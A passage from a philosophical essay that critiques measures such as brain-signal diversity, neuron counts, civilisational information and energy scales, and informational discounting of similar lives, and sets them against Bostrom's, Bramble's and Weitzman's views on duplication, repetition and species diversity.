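Schartner, Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2017), in *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity*, measured brain activity without a magnetic pulse. They turned short recordings into strings of ones and zeros and used an algorithm that splits each string into pieces that differ from all earlier pieces. Ten zeros split into four pieces (0, 00, 000 and 0000), while the string 0100011011 splits into six (0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11). More pieces mean greater signal diversity, and a random string scores close to the maximum.

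Schartner and colleagues compared the same people after a psychedelic drug and after a placebo, with 15 participants for LSD, 19 for ketamine and 14 for psilocybin. The diversity measure that rose most consistently was higher in 93% of participants on LSD, 100% on ketamine and 86% on psilocybin, though the increase for psilocybin was not statistically significant. They describe the psychedelic state as an elevated level of consciousness "as measured by neural signal diversity", but urge caution about calling it a "higher" state.

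Their caution seems right. For ketamine and psilocybin, people whose signal diversity rose more tended to report a more intense experience. But the intensity score averaged answers about many things, including fear of losing control of one's mind and feelings of inner peace, so it doesn't separate good trips from bad ones. If signal diversity measured moral weight, we would also have a stronger reason to relieve someone's headache just after they took LSD.

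The same drugs affect PCI differently. *Increased signal diversity/complexity of spontaneous EEG, but not evoked EEG responses* found that a low dose of ketamine raised the diversity of ongoing brain activity but did not significantly change PCI. *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* reports the same contrast for psilocybin. One explanation is that diversity mainly reflects how varied the activity is over time, whereas PCI also depends on how strongly brain areas affect each other. Neuroscientists can learn from both measures, but someone using them to assign moral weight would have to choose one. If they chose signal diversity, a person's moral weight could change when that person closed their eyes, because the ketamine study found that closing the eyes affected the score.

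Deep meditation is another difficult case, because a monk may be wide awake with hardly a thought in his mind. If this made his brain activity easier to compress, a ranking by complexity would give an hour of his meditation less weight than an hour of worrying. A newborn's brain differs from an adult's in so many ways that a lower score might only show that it is immature. Comparing a baby's scores when awake and asleep could help us find out whether it is conscious, but comparing its scores with its mother's would not show which of them was in more pain.

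### Counting neurons

Researchers can't measure PCI in every species, so people who compare the welfare of animals sometimes use a simpler measure, the number of neurons. Rethink Priorities lists several writers who have suggested neuron counts as a rough proxy for moral weight, including Brian Tomasik, William MacAskill, Scott Alexander, and Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears. They use the count as a multiplier. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken about 220 million, so human welfare would weigh about 390 times as much as the same amount of chicken welfare.

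Researchers can count neurons, at least in principle, and the results roughly match many people's intuitions about which animals matter more. In *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, the full report behind Rethink Priorities' critique, Shriver also says that using neuron counts is a clear improvement on ignoring animals. According to Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals*, people eat about 69 billion chickens each year. Even if each chicken counted for only 1/390 of a person, together they would count as much as 177 million people. Critics who think this multiplier undervalues chickens can therefore still agree with its supporters that factory farming is a very serious problem.

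However, the count includes the cerebellum, which by Tononi's figures contains about four-fifths of a person's neurons but contributes very little to consciousness. By this measure, someone who lost their cerebellum would keep only a fifth of their moral weight, although they could feel pain much as before. Alexander avoids this by counting only cortical neurons, of which a cow has about six times as many as a chicken. This is more sensible, but it requires deciding which neurons matter before counting them.

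Rethink Priorities considers three arguments for using neuron counts as a proxy for moral weight. One is that animals with more neurons are more intelligent, and that more intelligent animals matter more. But birds have small neurons because they need to be light, and how much information a brain can process also depends on how its neurons connect and how fast signals travel between them. Most people also don't think a child's pain matters less because the child would score lower than an adult on an intelligence test. Intelligence may even make some pain easier to bear, since a person at the dentist can remember that it will soon be over, while a frightened animal may not know that.

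Another argument is that more neurons produce more consciousness, or more intense pleasure and pain. Some studies have found that people who are more sensitive to pain have a thicker cortex in one region, but others have linked greater pain to smaller pain-related brain regions. Brain scans can't yet measure pain reliably across all situations, and the pattern of activity seems to matter more than the number of active neurons.

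The remaining argument is that an animal needs a minimum number of neurons for any ability that affects its welfare. To feel pain, for example, it probably needs some way to represent its body and register how strong the pain is. Rethink Priorities accepts this, but it doesn't follow that each neuron beyond that minimum adds moral weight. Bees have very small brains, yet they can recognise by sight an object they have only touched, and they seem to play.

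Rethink Priorities recommends combining neuron counts with evidence about what each species can do and feel in a single score. This would probably be fairer to small animals with surprising abilities, because researchers could count play towards a bee's score whatever its neuron count.

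## Ranking societies by the information they store and produce

Several scholars have used features such as libraries, power stations and armies to score how developed or complex a society is. Most of them want to explain history and don't claim that societies with higher scores are better. Other writers do claim that a civilisation ought to have more knowledge, complexity or energy, but they need a further argument for why that would be good.

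### Sagan's lettered scale

The Soviet astrophysicist Nikolai Kardashev classified civilisations by how much power they could use to communicate across space. A Type I civilisation has about as much as humanity used for all purposes in his day, a Type II as much as a star emits, and a Type III as much as a galaxy emits. In *The Cosmic Connection*, Carl Sagan (1973) proposed adding a letter to the type for the information a civilisation stores, meaning the number of yes-or-no statements it knows about itself and the universe. A stands for a million bits, and each later letter for ten times as many as the one before.

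Sagan estimated humanity's letter rating by counting books. At 5 bits per character, an ordinary book contains about three million bits, so a library of ten million volumes contains 3 × 10¹³ bits. He added an allowance for pictures, recorded oral tradition and what we know from birth, and arrived at 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁵ bits. He rated this H, although if A is a million bits and each letter is ten times the last, 10¹⁴ bits is I.

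Sagan also compared the letter A to the game Twenty Questions, in which twenty answers can single out one of about a million things. But twenty yes-or-no answers carry only 20 bits, so he seems to have confused the number of things a player can tell apart with the number of answers needed.

Sagan doesn't say a civilisation with a later letter on his scale is worth more, and one of his examples suggests otherwise. He cites an estimate that the surviving works of ancient Greek writers amount to about a billion bits, or some 330 ordinary books. The ten-million-volume library has 30,000 times as many bits, but few people would think it has contributed 30,000 times as much to civilisation.

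### Energy per kilogram

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson thinks information is too hard to define and measure to serve as a general scale of complexity. Chaisson (2014), in *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, points out that a lungfish's genome has about 133 billion base pairs, compared with 3.2 billion in the human genome. He prefers energy rate density, the power flowing through a system divided by its mass. For a society, he counts all the energy people use but only the mass of the people, leaving out their buildings and vehicles.

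| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| The Sun | 0.0002 |
| Human body | 2 |
| Hunter-gatherers 300,000 years ago | 4 |
| Early farmers | 10 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Humanity today | 50 |
| People in the United States | 200 |
| Boeing 747 | 2,700 |

By this measure, a jumbo jet is more than 13 times as complex as the society that built it. Chaisson accepts such results. He suggests that birds may score higher than human bodies because flying is more complex than anything our bodies do on the ground. He also denies that evolution has a direction or that humans are its high point.

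Energy rate density would be a poor measure of how well a society is doing, whatever its merits as a measure of complexity. If a country insulated all its houses, people could stay just as warm with less fuel, and the country's score would fall.

### Morris's index of social development

The historian Ian Morris wanted to explain why Western countries came to dominate the world. In *Social Development* (2010), he defines social development as a group's ability to master its physical and intellectual environment and get things done. He scores it by adding up points for energy use per person, the size of the largest city, war-making capacity and information technology. For each measure, the society that did best in 2000 gets 250 points, and other societies get points in proportion.

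To score information technology, Morris starts with literacy and numeracy. Each 1% of adult men with full skills adds half a point, and men with weaker skills add less. He then includes a score for women and multiplies the total by a factor for the available technology, which is 2.5 for the electronic media of 2000 but only 0.01 for everything before electricity. A society with only printed books would score 100 × 0.01 = 1 point out of 250, even if every adult could read and write well.

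Morris says that the index is "not a yardstick for measuring the moral worth of different communities". Modern Japan scores higher than medieval Japan, but he says this implies nothing about whether its people are worthier or happier. Treating the scores as measures of worth would make people's worth depend heavily on military power. In 2000, the United States scored 906 points and the most developed part of East Asia 565, and about 70% of that gap comes from war-making capacity.

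### Seshat's single dimension

Seshat is a database in which historians and archaeologists record features of past societies. In 2018, Peter Turchin and colleagues used it to compare 414 societies from 30 regions over the last 10,000 years. They grouped 51 variables into nine characteristics, including population, territory, levels of government, money, writing and the kinds of texts people produced. A single score combining all nine accounted for about three-quarters of the variation between societies.

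This is good evidence that these characteristics tend to grow together, so a historian who knows a society's population can make a decent guess about whether it had writing. It doesn't show that a society with a high score was a good place to live, because none of the nine characteristics measures how healthy, free or happy people were.

Seshat has also had trouble with societies that left no written records. In 2019, some of its researchers published a study of when people began to believe in gods who punish wrongdoing. They retracted it in 2021, after critics showed that it had treated missing evidence about belief in such gods as evidence that people didn't believe in them. This kind of coding makes societies without writing appear to have lacked anything that nobody recorded.

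### An oral society and the Roman Empire

Suppose we use Sagan's scale to compare an oral society of 500 adults with the Roman Empire in about 1 CE. We can roughly assume that Rome's libraries and archives held 100,000 different scrolls of 10,000 words each. At 25 bits per word, which is within Sagan's range, the scrolls would contain 25 billion bits.

Sagan's definition concerns what a civilisation knows, so we could also count what people remember. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that an adult remembers roughly a billion bits. Suppose everyone in a society shares 99% of this, and the other 10 million bits differ from person to person. The oral society then knows about 1 billion + 500 × 10 million = 6 billion bits. If the empire had 30 million adults, it knew about 300 trillion bits.

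For Morris's index, we can give the oral society the score he gives to hunter-gatherers near the end of the last Ice Age.

| Measure | Oral society | Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Sagan's scale, writing only | 0 bits, no letter | 25 billion bits, letter E |
| Sagan's scale, including memory | 6 billion bits, letter D | 300 trillion bits, letter I |
| Bits per adult, including memory | 12 million | 10 million |
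| Morris: energy | 4.36 | 33.78 |
| Morris: largest city | 0 | 9.36 |
| Morris: war-making | 0 | 0.12 |
| Morris: information technology | 0 | 0.04 |
| Morris: total | 4.36 | 43.30 |

The oral society isn't on Sagan's scale if we count only writing, but it comes one letter below all of Rome's scrolls if we include memory. Rome still scores far higher overall, mostly because it has 60,000 times as many adults. Roman adults' memories contain about 12,000 times as much information as the scrolls, so writing hardly affects Rome's total. The figures per adult depend heavily on how much people's memories overlap, and people in a large empire probably had less in common than this example assumes.

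On Morris's index, Rome scores about ten times as high as the oral society. Writing contributes less than a thousandth of Rome's points, while energy contributes 78%. So although the index includes information technology, for ancient societies it mostly measures how much energy people used.

Morris gives purely oral information systems a score of zero by definition. He argues that human brains are the same everywhere, so what people know by heart cancels out when we compare societies. He also says that we cannot measure the oral knowledge of societies that have disappeared, and that writing greatly increased people's ability to store and share what they knew.

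These are good reasons if we want to know which of two regions was ahead. But the cancelling works only for the difference between two scores, not their ratio. Suppose we gave both societies another 50 points for what people know by heart. Rome would still be 38.94 points ahead, but its score would be only 1.7 times as high, rather than ten times. Someone who used the scores to weigh lives would count members of the oral society for much less because of a zero point that Morris chose for a different purpose.

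### Health, slavery and conquest

Neither scale includes health. In studied hunter-gatherer groups, a little over 40% of children died before the age of 15, according to a 2007 review by Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan. Rome scores higher than hunter-gatherers, but most historians think its children were no more likely to survive to that age, although there are few reliable figures.

The scales also leave out equality. Roman Italy alone probably had a million or more slaves. Morris's energy score is an average, so it would be the same whether everyone used a similar amount or a few rich households used most of the energy.

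The average leaves out many of an empire's subjects. Morris scores only the most developed part of each region, because a score for the whole of the West in 1900 would combine industrial England with Russia's peasants and Australia's ranchers. That makes sense for his question, but in 1 CE the part he scores is the central Mediterranean. A slave in a Spanish silver mine could make Italy richer, and so help raise Rome's score, without being included in it.

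The best defence of empires is that they eventually made people safer. Morris (2012) argues in *The Evolution of War* that larger societies absorbed groups that had lost wars, and that over the long run their governments reduced violence within their borders and made people more prosperous as a side effect. If so, many descendants of conquered people had better lives than they would have without the conquest.

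That is a serious argument, but its conclusion depends on safety and prosperity, which we could measure directly. War-making capacity would be just as high if the army used it to massacre the empire's subjects. Even if conquest helped later generations, the people it killed wouldn't count for less.

### What people can remember without writing

Oral traditions preserve some information, but researchers disagree about how much and how accurately. For many centuries, teachers in India passed on the Rigveda, a collection of more than a thousand Sanskrit hymns, by recitation. Students learn the verses word by word, and some also repeat neighbouring words in different orders, which makes mistakes easier to notice. The anthropologist Jack Goody doubted that anyone could have kept such a long text fixed without writing, but other scholars think the methods of recitation were enough.

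The Rigveda has about 150,000 words. By Sagan's method, that is around 4 million bits, only a little more than an ordinary book. The number of bits does not measure how hard it was to preserve the text.

Most oral performers don't aim for this kind of accuracy, even when they say they do. In the 1930s, Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded singers of epic poems in Yugoslavia. Lord reported that singers insisted they had repeated a song word for word when the recordings showed clear differences. The story usually stayed much the same, but the singer composed much of the wording during the performance.

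In 2016, Patrick Nunn and Nicholas Reid published stories from 21 places around the coast of Australia in which the sea floods the land. They argue that Aboriginal people have been telling these stories since the sea level stopped rising about 7,000 years ago. The historian David Henige had already objected that claims about such old traditions are almost impossible to disprove. People might see an island near the shore, for example, and make up a story about how it got there. Nunn and Reid reply that so many similar stories are unlikely to have separate origins, and that Aboriginal families had strict ways of checking that stories were told correctly.

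Even if Nunn and Reid are right, a story about a flood contains few bits. Much of what people in oral societies know is practical and never becomes a story or a poem. In the 1950s, the anthropologist Harold Conklin found that the Hanunóo people of the Philippines distinguished more than 1,600 kinds of plants, more than the number of species botanists recognised in the same area. A list of the names would fit on a few pages, but learning to recognise and use the plants takes years.

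This doesn't give us a reliable number of bits for an oral society, but it does show that zero is the wrong measure of how much its members know. It also shows that counting bits would rank a long text above a short piece of advice that saved more lives.

### Arguments for using more energy

Chaisson has moved from measuring societies to advising them. In *Energy Budgets of Evolving Nations and Their Growing Cities* (2022), he writes that developing nations whose people use more and more energy seem destined to endure, as do developed nations whose use stays nearly flat, while those whose use is falling "seem likely to fail". He concludes that humanity will need more energy this century and that it should come from the Sun.

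This is good advice for people who lack electricity or clean cooking fuel because of what they could do with the energy. Energy use also falls in a country that insulates its houses, yet nobody there is worse off. Anyone forecasting that countries with falling energy use will fail would also need to distinguish a nation that is collapsing from one that has found a better way to keep warm.

Robert Freitas's *Xenology*, a study of what extraterrestrial life might be like, suggests that we may regard a living thing as "inefficient" to the extent that it uses energy for anything other than processing information. It cites a hypothesis that systems are more likely to survive if they devote more of their energy to information, up to some limit, and concludes that "it is always better to be smarter". Even if the hypothesis is true, this conclusion doesn't follow for anyone who wants something besides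 survival. For example, a couple who spend the evening dancing use most of their energy to move their bodies, and trying to use less would defeat the purpose of dancing.

Effective accelerationism makes a more ambitious argument. Two pseudonymous writers, one of whom turned out to be the physicist Guillaume Verdon, started this movement online in 2022. Their case goes roughly like this:

1. According to the physicist Jeremy England, matter that receives energy from outside tends to settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing and dissipating it.
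2. Living things, markets and technologies are such arrangements, and competition keeps improving them.
3. Civilisations that capture more energy are therefore more likely to survive and spread.
4. We should help this process along by speeding up technological progress, including AI, and climbing Kardashev's scale.

The most persuasive part of this case concerns economic growth rather than physics, and someone who cares only about welfare could accept all of it. Growth has paid for vaccines, sewers and schools, and no planner could have predicted all the inventions that made it possible. A society that stopped growing might also be less able to deal with the next disaster.

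But growth is then good because of what it does for people, and we should slow it down when it would do them more harm than good. The appeal to thermodynamics is meant to support growth more generally, but it can't, because the first three steps describe what tends to happen and the last is a claim about what we ought to do. A forest fire dissipates energy much faster than the forest did, but that doesn't give us a reason to start one. The argument also differs from Musk's wish to expand the scale and scope of consciousness, because it would work equally well in a universe where nobody was conscious.

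Wiener wanted people to resist entropy, and Solis also associates it with what is bad. Effective accelerationists draw the opposite moral from the same physics and welcome a process that produces entropy faster. If the second law of thermodynamics is compatible with both attitudes, we can't use it to choose between them.

The physics is also open to dispute. Chaisson finds no sign in his data that systems maximise the energy they use or the entropy they produce. He thinks that stars, animals and societies each have a range of energy flow that suits them, and that too much or too little destroys them.

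### The argument that ethics needs complex systems

Solis's main argument for giving intrinsic value to complex systems, such as people, societies and ecosystems, is that without them nobody could make moral decisions, and so there would be no ethics.

This shows that complex systems are necessary for something important, which is a reason to give them instrumental value. The Sun is necessary for ethics too. Solis leaves it out because nothing we do can affect it. That explains why we have no duties towards the Sun, but it doesn't explain why the Sun's value should differ in kind from that of complex systems.

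Solis places a higher value on small societies than they receive on the scales. He says we should not stand by while a complex system such as "a threatened native tribe" disappears, and he mentions it alongside pandas and rainforests. This protects the tribe as a system. If its young people wanted to move to a city, their leaving might make them happier but destroy the system, and the theory would need a criterion for whether that was a loss.

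His test for what deserves to be preserved could also harm small societies, because it counts against simple forms of life that do substantial harm to more complex ones. He doesn't apply this to human groups, and he thinks every existing measure of complexity is too flawed for such comparisons. But if a government had a measure it trusted and a village refused to make way for a dam, the government could describe the village as a simple system harming a complex one.

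### Deutsch's case against static societies

The physicist David Deutsch makes the best argument for knowledge in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls a society static if it changes so slowly that its members don't notice. He argues that people always have problems they want to solve, so a society can stay the same for centuries only by preventing them from thinking of improvements and trying them out. It does this through customs and beliefs that make people afraid to question them. Its members therefore suffer from problems they could have solved, and the society may perish when it faces a new problem. A dynamic society encourages criticism, so it can keep correcting its mistakes.

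A library full of astrology would score well on Sagan's scale, but Deutsch would say it contains very little knowledge, so he isn't recommending that we store more bits. His argument is also about what happens to people. A child dying of an infection needs an antibiotic, and a society that punishes new ideas will not discover one. We can accept this argument without thinking that knowledge is good in itself.

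The argument is weaker when applied to all small, stable societies. Some may change little because their members are fairly content, or because a few hundred people can't invent as much as a few hundred million. They may also change more than outsiders realise, since nobody has written down how people used to do things. Aboriginal Australians had to adapt when the sea covered large areas of their land, whether or not their stories preserve the memory of it. To show that a society is static in Deutsch's sense, we would need evidence that it suppresses criticism, which a low score for writing or energy does not provide.

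Deutsch thinks a society that suppresses criticism harms its own members. A girl whose elders forbid her to ask questions may never contribute anything to the world's knowledge. If she matters for her own sake, we have a reason to help her even if she only wants to learn to read a letter from her brother, whereas if only knowledge matters, we have little reason to help her unless she might make a discovery.

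## Whether a second, similar life counts in full

Thousands of girls may hope to learn to read so that they can read a letter from a brother. If we value their lives by the information in all of them taken together, the first girl counts in full, and each girl after her adds only what makes her life different from those already counted. Most people would say the second girl matters as much as the first, although hardly anyone would say this about the second copy of a book.

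### Ten bits for a thousand people

Let *x* be a complete record of one life. To describe N identical lives, we need a program that outputs *x*, the number N, and an instruction to repeat *x* that many times. The instruction has a fixed length and N takes about log₂ N bits, so

K(N copies of *x*) ≈ K(*x*) + log₂ N.

If one life takes a billion bits to describe, 1,024 identical lives take a billion and ten. The other 1,023 lives add 10 bits in total, or about a hundredth of a bit each. Another 1,024 would add one more bit. The same arithmetic made Musk's extra robots nearly worthless to a curious AI.

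None of the 1,024 people has a better claim than the others to be the one who counts in full. If any one of them died, the total would fall by log₂(1,024/1,023), or 0.0014 bits. Across all 1,024 people, these losses add up to about 1.4 bits, while the remaining billion bits would disappear only if everyone died. Someone who valued the total would have a strong reason to keep at least one of them alive and almost no reason to protect any particular person.

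For lives that are alike but not identical, Grünwald and Vitányi's theorem about two objects extends to any number of them:

K(*x*₁, …, *x*_N) ≈ K(*x*₁) + K(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + K(*x*_N | *x*₁, …, *x*_N₋₁).

Here K(*x*₂ | *x*₁) is the complexity of the second record given the first. Suppose a village has 100 farmers, and 900 of the 1,000 pages in each farmer's record are common to all, as they were for the dairy farmer and the neighbour. Together the records take 900 + 100 × 100 = 10,900 pages. The records of 100 people with nothing in common would take 100,000 pages, so on average a villager counts for about a ninth as much as one of those people.

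The discount applies to whatever the villagers share, including their suffering. If all 100 have the same migraine every Thursday, a few lines in the shared part of the description cover it. Curing one villager would lengthen the description by about 6.6 bits, and so would curing 99, because in either case it would have to identify the one villager who differs from the rest.

Scoring each life separately and then adding the scores avoids discounting a life for resembling another, which is why the additive rule for logical depth counted the destroyed twin as a loss. But addition is hard to defend on the basis of information alone, since 1,024 copies of a record don't contain 1,024 times as much information as one. Someone who adds the scores has already decided that each individual should count separately. Addition also doesn't remove the discount for repetition within a life, so the farmer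 would still score low.

### Spare copies of a book

The discount seems right for books. People can still read a novel after a fire destroys 1,023 of its 1,024 copies, but not after a fire destroys its only copy, so a librarian who can save only one book should save the unique one. A second copy is useful as insurance, and a tenth is less useful.

Variety among people may also be worth something. Many of us would find a world of 1,024 identical people worse than a world of 1,024 different people, even if everyone in both were equally happy. But we could still think that each of the identical people matters a great deal, whereas the informational discount leaves almost no value for anyone after the first.

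A novel is good for its readers, many of whom can use the same copy in turn, whereas a person's life is good or bad for the person living it. If a woman has a toothache, it doesn't help her that someone exactly like her in another town is comfortable. To extend the discount from books to minds, we need a reason to think that two minds in the same state are in some sense only one.

### One experience or two

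In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or share one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. This question is different from whether there are two people, since one person might have two identical experiences at once, or two people might share a single experience.

The best support for discounting copies is Unification, the view that the same pain in two brains is a single pain, which counts once because it happens once. The philosopher Arnold Zuboff defends this view with a thought experiment about two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, both receiving the same sensations. A surgeon swaps a small part of one brain for the matching part of the other, and repeats this until all the matter has changed places. If you were one of these brains, you would end up at the other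 end of the table, yet there would be no moment at which you moved. Zuboff concludes that you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that each lump of brain matter has its own experience at every stage, so there are two experiences whether we say that the brains changed places or that they exchanged their matter.

Bostrom also gives several arguments for Duplication. If Unification were true, there would be no moral objection to copying a brain in severe pain, at least if only pleasure and pain matter, because the copy would add no pain. Unification would also make your experience depend on distant events. Your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state that no other brain had ever been in, and stop two minutes later, when it entered a state that had already occurred in another galaxy.

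The universe may well be infinite. If it is, current physics implies that every possible human brain state occurs somewhere, whatever we do. Under Unification, we could then never cause any pain or pleasure, because every experience would already exist. Bostrom thinks it much more plausible that we can still affect what people feel.

Under Unification, we would also have trouble learning from evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang at 2.7 kelvin, but in an infinite universe some observers will wrongly measure 3.1. We trust our own measurement because, if the true temperature is 2.7, far more observers get that result than 3.1. But if identical experiences in different brains count as one experience, correct measurements would be no more common than mistaken ones.

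The argument about an infinite universe also counts against valuing the total amount of information. A very short program can print every possible book, although it would never finish. If the universe contains every possible life, its description may be short too, and rescuing or harming someone would not change it. We could measure only the information in the region we can affect, but then a man would count in full if his double lived just outside that region and hardly at all if his double lived just inside it.

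Even if Unification were true, it would apply only to exactly identical experiences. The farmer's headache and the neighbour's differ at least slightly, so there are two headaches, and Unification gives us no reason to discount either. The informational measure would still discount the neighbour's life by 90%.

### The hundredth cup of coffee

Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, argues that repeated experiences within a single life count for less. Bramble is a hedonist, so he thinks only pleasures and pains make a life go well or badly for the person living it. A standard objection to hedonism is based on the case of Porky, a man who spends many happy years in a pigsty having sex with the pigs. He is never ill, lonely or bored, yet few people think his life goes as well as a normal one, however long it lasts.

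Bramble answers that the pleasures of love, learning and art are more pleasurable than Porky's, although we may notice them less because they build up slowly and absorb our attention. Porky's pleasures also soon become repetitive, and Bramble claims that a "purely repeated" pleasure, which adds nothing qualitatively new, contributes nothing in itself to how well someone's life goes as a whole. Friendships and novels keep providing new pleasures because each friend and each novel is different.

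Bramble considers two awkward cases: Mary, who enjoys the same coffee every morning, and a walker who has smelled gardenias a hundred times and still finds the scent glorious. He replies that a familiar pleasure often contains something new, such as a better appreciation of the coffee or a different conversation over it. Repeated pleasures can also refresh us and keep us going until the next new one, so they are useful even if they add nothing in themselves.

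These replies cover most of ordinary life, but not the case of a man who asks for his usual coffee an hour before he dies. The coffee tastes as it always has, and he has no time left for it to refresh him. Bramble's view implies that enjoying it does him no good in itself. Yet most of us would still make the coffee and think we were doing it for him.

Bramble also considers the objection that variety matters only because we get bored without it. He accepts that boredom is one reason, but suspects that we lose interest in familiar things partly because we sense they offer fewer new pleasures. He admits that this is speculation. It also wouldn't explain why some people never tire of a familiar pleasure, such as their morning coffee.

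His view gives much more value to the lives of people who resemble each other than the informational measures do. A pleasure that is new to Mary counts in full even if a billion people have had it before. The farmer's neighbour therefore loses nothing by living like the farmer, but both would gain little from their tenth year of enjoying the same work.

### Each person bears their own pain

The main objection to discounting similar people is that each of them has to live through whatever happens to them. When a hundred people suffer the same burns in a fire, the fiftieth patient's pain is as bad for her as if she were the only one hurt. She needs morphine just as much, even if treating the others leaves less of it.

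Philosophers call the underlying idea the separateness of persons. A woman may reasonably accept a painful operation now for the sake of her health later. But if we hurt one person to benefit another, the person we hurt gets nothing in return. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), objected that utilitarians treat a group as though it were one person who could make such trades.

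Utilitarians disagree about what follows, but they still count the fiftieth patient's pain in full. The informational discount goes further than the utilitarianism that Rawls and Nozick attacked, because under it her pain would lose most of its weight just by resembling other people's.

John Taurek argued in 1977 that suffering does not add up across people, because nobody feels the total. He concluded that someone who can save either one stranger or five others may toss a coin, which gives everyone the same chance. This conflicts with counting a second, similar sufferer for less, even though his premise might seem to support it. If the five were exact copies of one another and the one stranger's record were slightly longer than theirs, the informational discount would require us to save the stranger without tossing a coin.

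### Whether to exempt pain

If we applied the discount to pleasures but not to pains, we would treat all hundred burns patients while still holding that a second identical happy life adds little. But most lives contain both pleasure and pain, and counting them by different rules gives strange totals.

Suppose each of 1,024 exact copies has 100 units of pleasure and 1 unit of pain in a lifetime. If we count the pleasure once and everyone's pain separately, one such life is worth 100 − 1 = 99, but all of them together are worth 100 − 1,024 = −924. The total becomes negative at the 101st person. We would have a reason to prevent most of these people from existing, although each would be glad to be alive.

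The same problem arises within a single life. Suppose Mary gets 10 units of pleasure from her coffee and 1 unit of discomfort from the cold kitchen floor every morning, without any variation. If the discount applies only to the pleasure, a year of mornings is worth 10 − 365 = −355. By this count, she would have been better off staying in bed all year, even though the pleasure outweighed the discomfort every morning.

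*Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019) presents this choice as a dilemma for Bramble. If repeated pains count and repeated pleasures don't, his view treats pleasure and pain too differently and gives implausible advice about how to make a life go well. If neither counts, a life of eternal pleasure can be just as good for someone as a life of eternal suffering. For example, two people might have already felt every kind of pleasure and pain they will ever feel. If one then repeats the pleasures forever and the other repeats the agonies, the repetition makes neither life better or worse on this view. The paper concludes that Bramble must give up his claim about repetition.

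There may be other good reasons to treat pleasure and pain differently. *The Asymmetry Thesis*, a doctoral dissertation, argues from empirical research that the two play asymmetrical roles in well-being. But if pain simply matters more than pleasure, we can give it more weight and still count every instance of both.

Some repeated pains may also do little harm. *Passé Pains* describes four kinds of cases in which a pain doesn't bother people and seems not to be bad for them. If someone no longer minds an old ache, perhaps we should count it for less. But the reason would be that they don't mind it, not that it is repeated, since plenty of people mind their hundredth migraine as much as their first.

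### Three cranes and a flood

Conservationists have a better reason to discount similarity, because a species that goes extinct may leave close relatives with many of the same genes. In the 1990s, the economist Martin Weitzman worked out how to measure what such an extinction would destroy. Weitzman (1993), in *What to Preserve*, defines the diversity V of a set of species S by the rule

V(S) = max [V(S without *i*) + *d*(*i*, S without *i*)],

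where *d* is the genetic distance between species *i* and its closest relative among the rest, and the maximum runs over every species we could remove first. We keep removing species until only one is left, which gets a fixed starting value.

Weitzman applied this to the world's fifteen crane species, with a starting value of 680. The Eurasian and hooded cranes are close relatives, 7 units apart. The sandhill crane is 114 units from the Eurasian and 138 from the hooded. For these three, the largest total is 680 + 138 + 7 = 825.

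| Species lost | Diversity left | Diversity lost |
|---|---|---|
| Eurasian | 818 | 7 |
| Hooded | 794 | 31 |
| Sandhill | 687 | 138 |
| Eurasian and hooded | 680 | 145 |

Losing both close relatives is barely worse than losing the sandhill alone. Either relative can disappear with little loss of diversity as long as the other survives, just as any one of the 1,024 copies could. Weitzman points out that if two populations were identical, the extinction of one would not reduce diversity.

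In *The Noah's Ark Problem*, Weitzman (1998) compares species to libraries and their genes to books. The ark is too small for every library, and the libraries share some books. Suppose that two libraries have 1,000 books each and share 900 of them. One has a 99% chance of surviving the flood and the other a 1% chance, and Noah can raise either chance by one percentage point. Helping the safe library saves 0.01 × (100 + 900 × 0.99) = 9.91 more distinct books on average. Helping the endangered one saves only 0.01 × (100 + 900 × 0.01) = 1.09, because the shared books will almost certainly survive anyway.

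Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019) uses the same probabilities to explain why the best plan in Weitzman's model protects a favoured group of species as much as possible and the others as little as possible. This makes sense for preserving books, but the farmer's and the neighbour's records overlap just as much as the libraries' books do. If these two were patients with the same chances of survival as the libraries, a doctor trying to save as many distinct pages as possible would give the only dose of a drug to the one almost sure to live, while a doctor counting lives would have no reason to prefer either.

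Weitzman also derived a simple formula for ranking species, which Courtois, Figuières and Mulier (2014), in *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact*, write as

R = (ΔP / C) × (D + U).

ΔP is how much a project would raise a species' chance of survival, and C is what the project costs. D is the species' distinctiveness, and U is how much people value it for other reasons, such as its beauty. Suppose a million dollars would raise the survival chance of any of the three cranes by 0.1. With D taken from the table and U set to zero, R is 13.8 for the sandhill, 3.1 for the hooded and 0.7 for the Eurasian. The Eurasian crane would need a U of 131 to match the sandhill's R.

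A crane's own welfare affects the ranking only if people care about it and we include their concern in U. Weitzman was advising people on how to preserve diversity, not on how to treat individual birds, so this is no objection to him. Courtois and colleagues object that the formula ignores how species affect each other, which makes it better suited to a zoo or a gene bank than to the wild. For example, it may be better to protect a prey species than its slightly more distinctive predator, because the predator needs the prey to survive.

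Sayre (2017), in *The Alexandrian Library of Life*, calls the comparison with libraries a flawed metaphor and suggests that species may be more like manuscripts than books. Printed copies are interchangeable, but scribes introduce differences each time they copy a text, so a surviving manuscript may be a poor replacement for a lost one.

### Rankings that conservationists use

The best-known ranking of this kind is EDGE, which stands for Evolutionarily Distinct and Globally Endangered. It combines a species' evolutionary distance from its closest living relatives with its risk of extinction. The Zoological Society of London introduced it in 2007 and supported projects for more than 120 EDGE species in almost 50 countries over the next 15 years. According to Lab Manager's *Metric for Prioritizing Conservation of ‘Evolutionarily Distinctive’ Species*, people use it to allocate conservation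 funding. The 2024 rankings in EDGE of Existence's *EDGE Lists* cover mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and several other groups.

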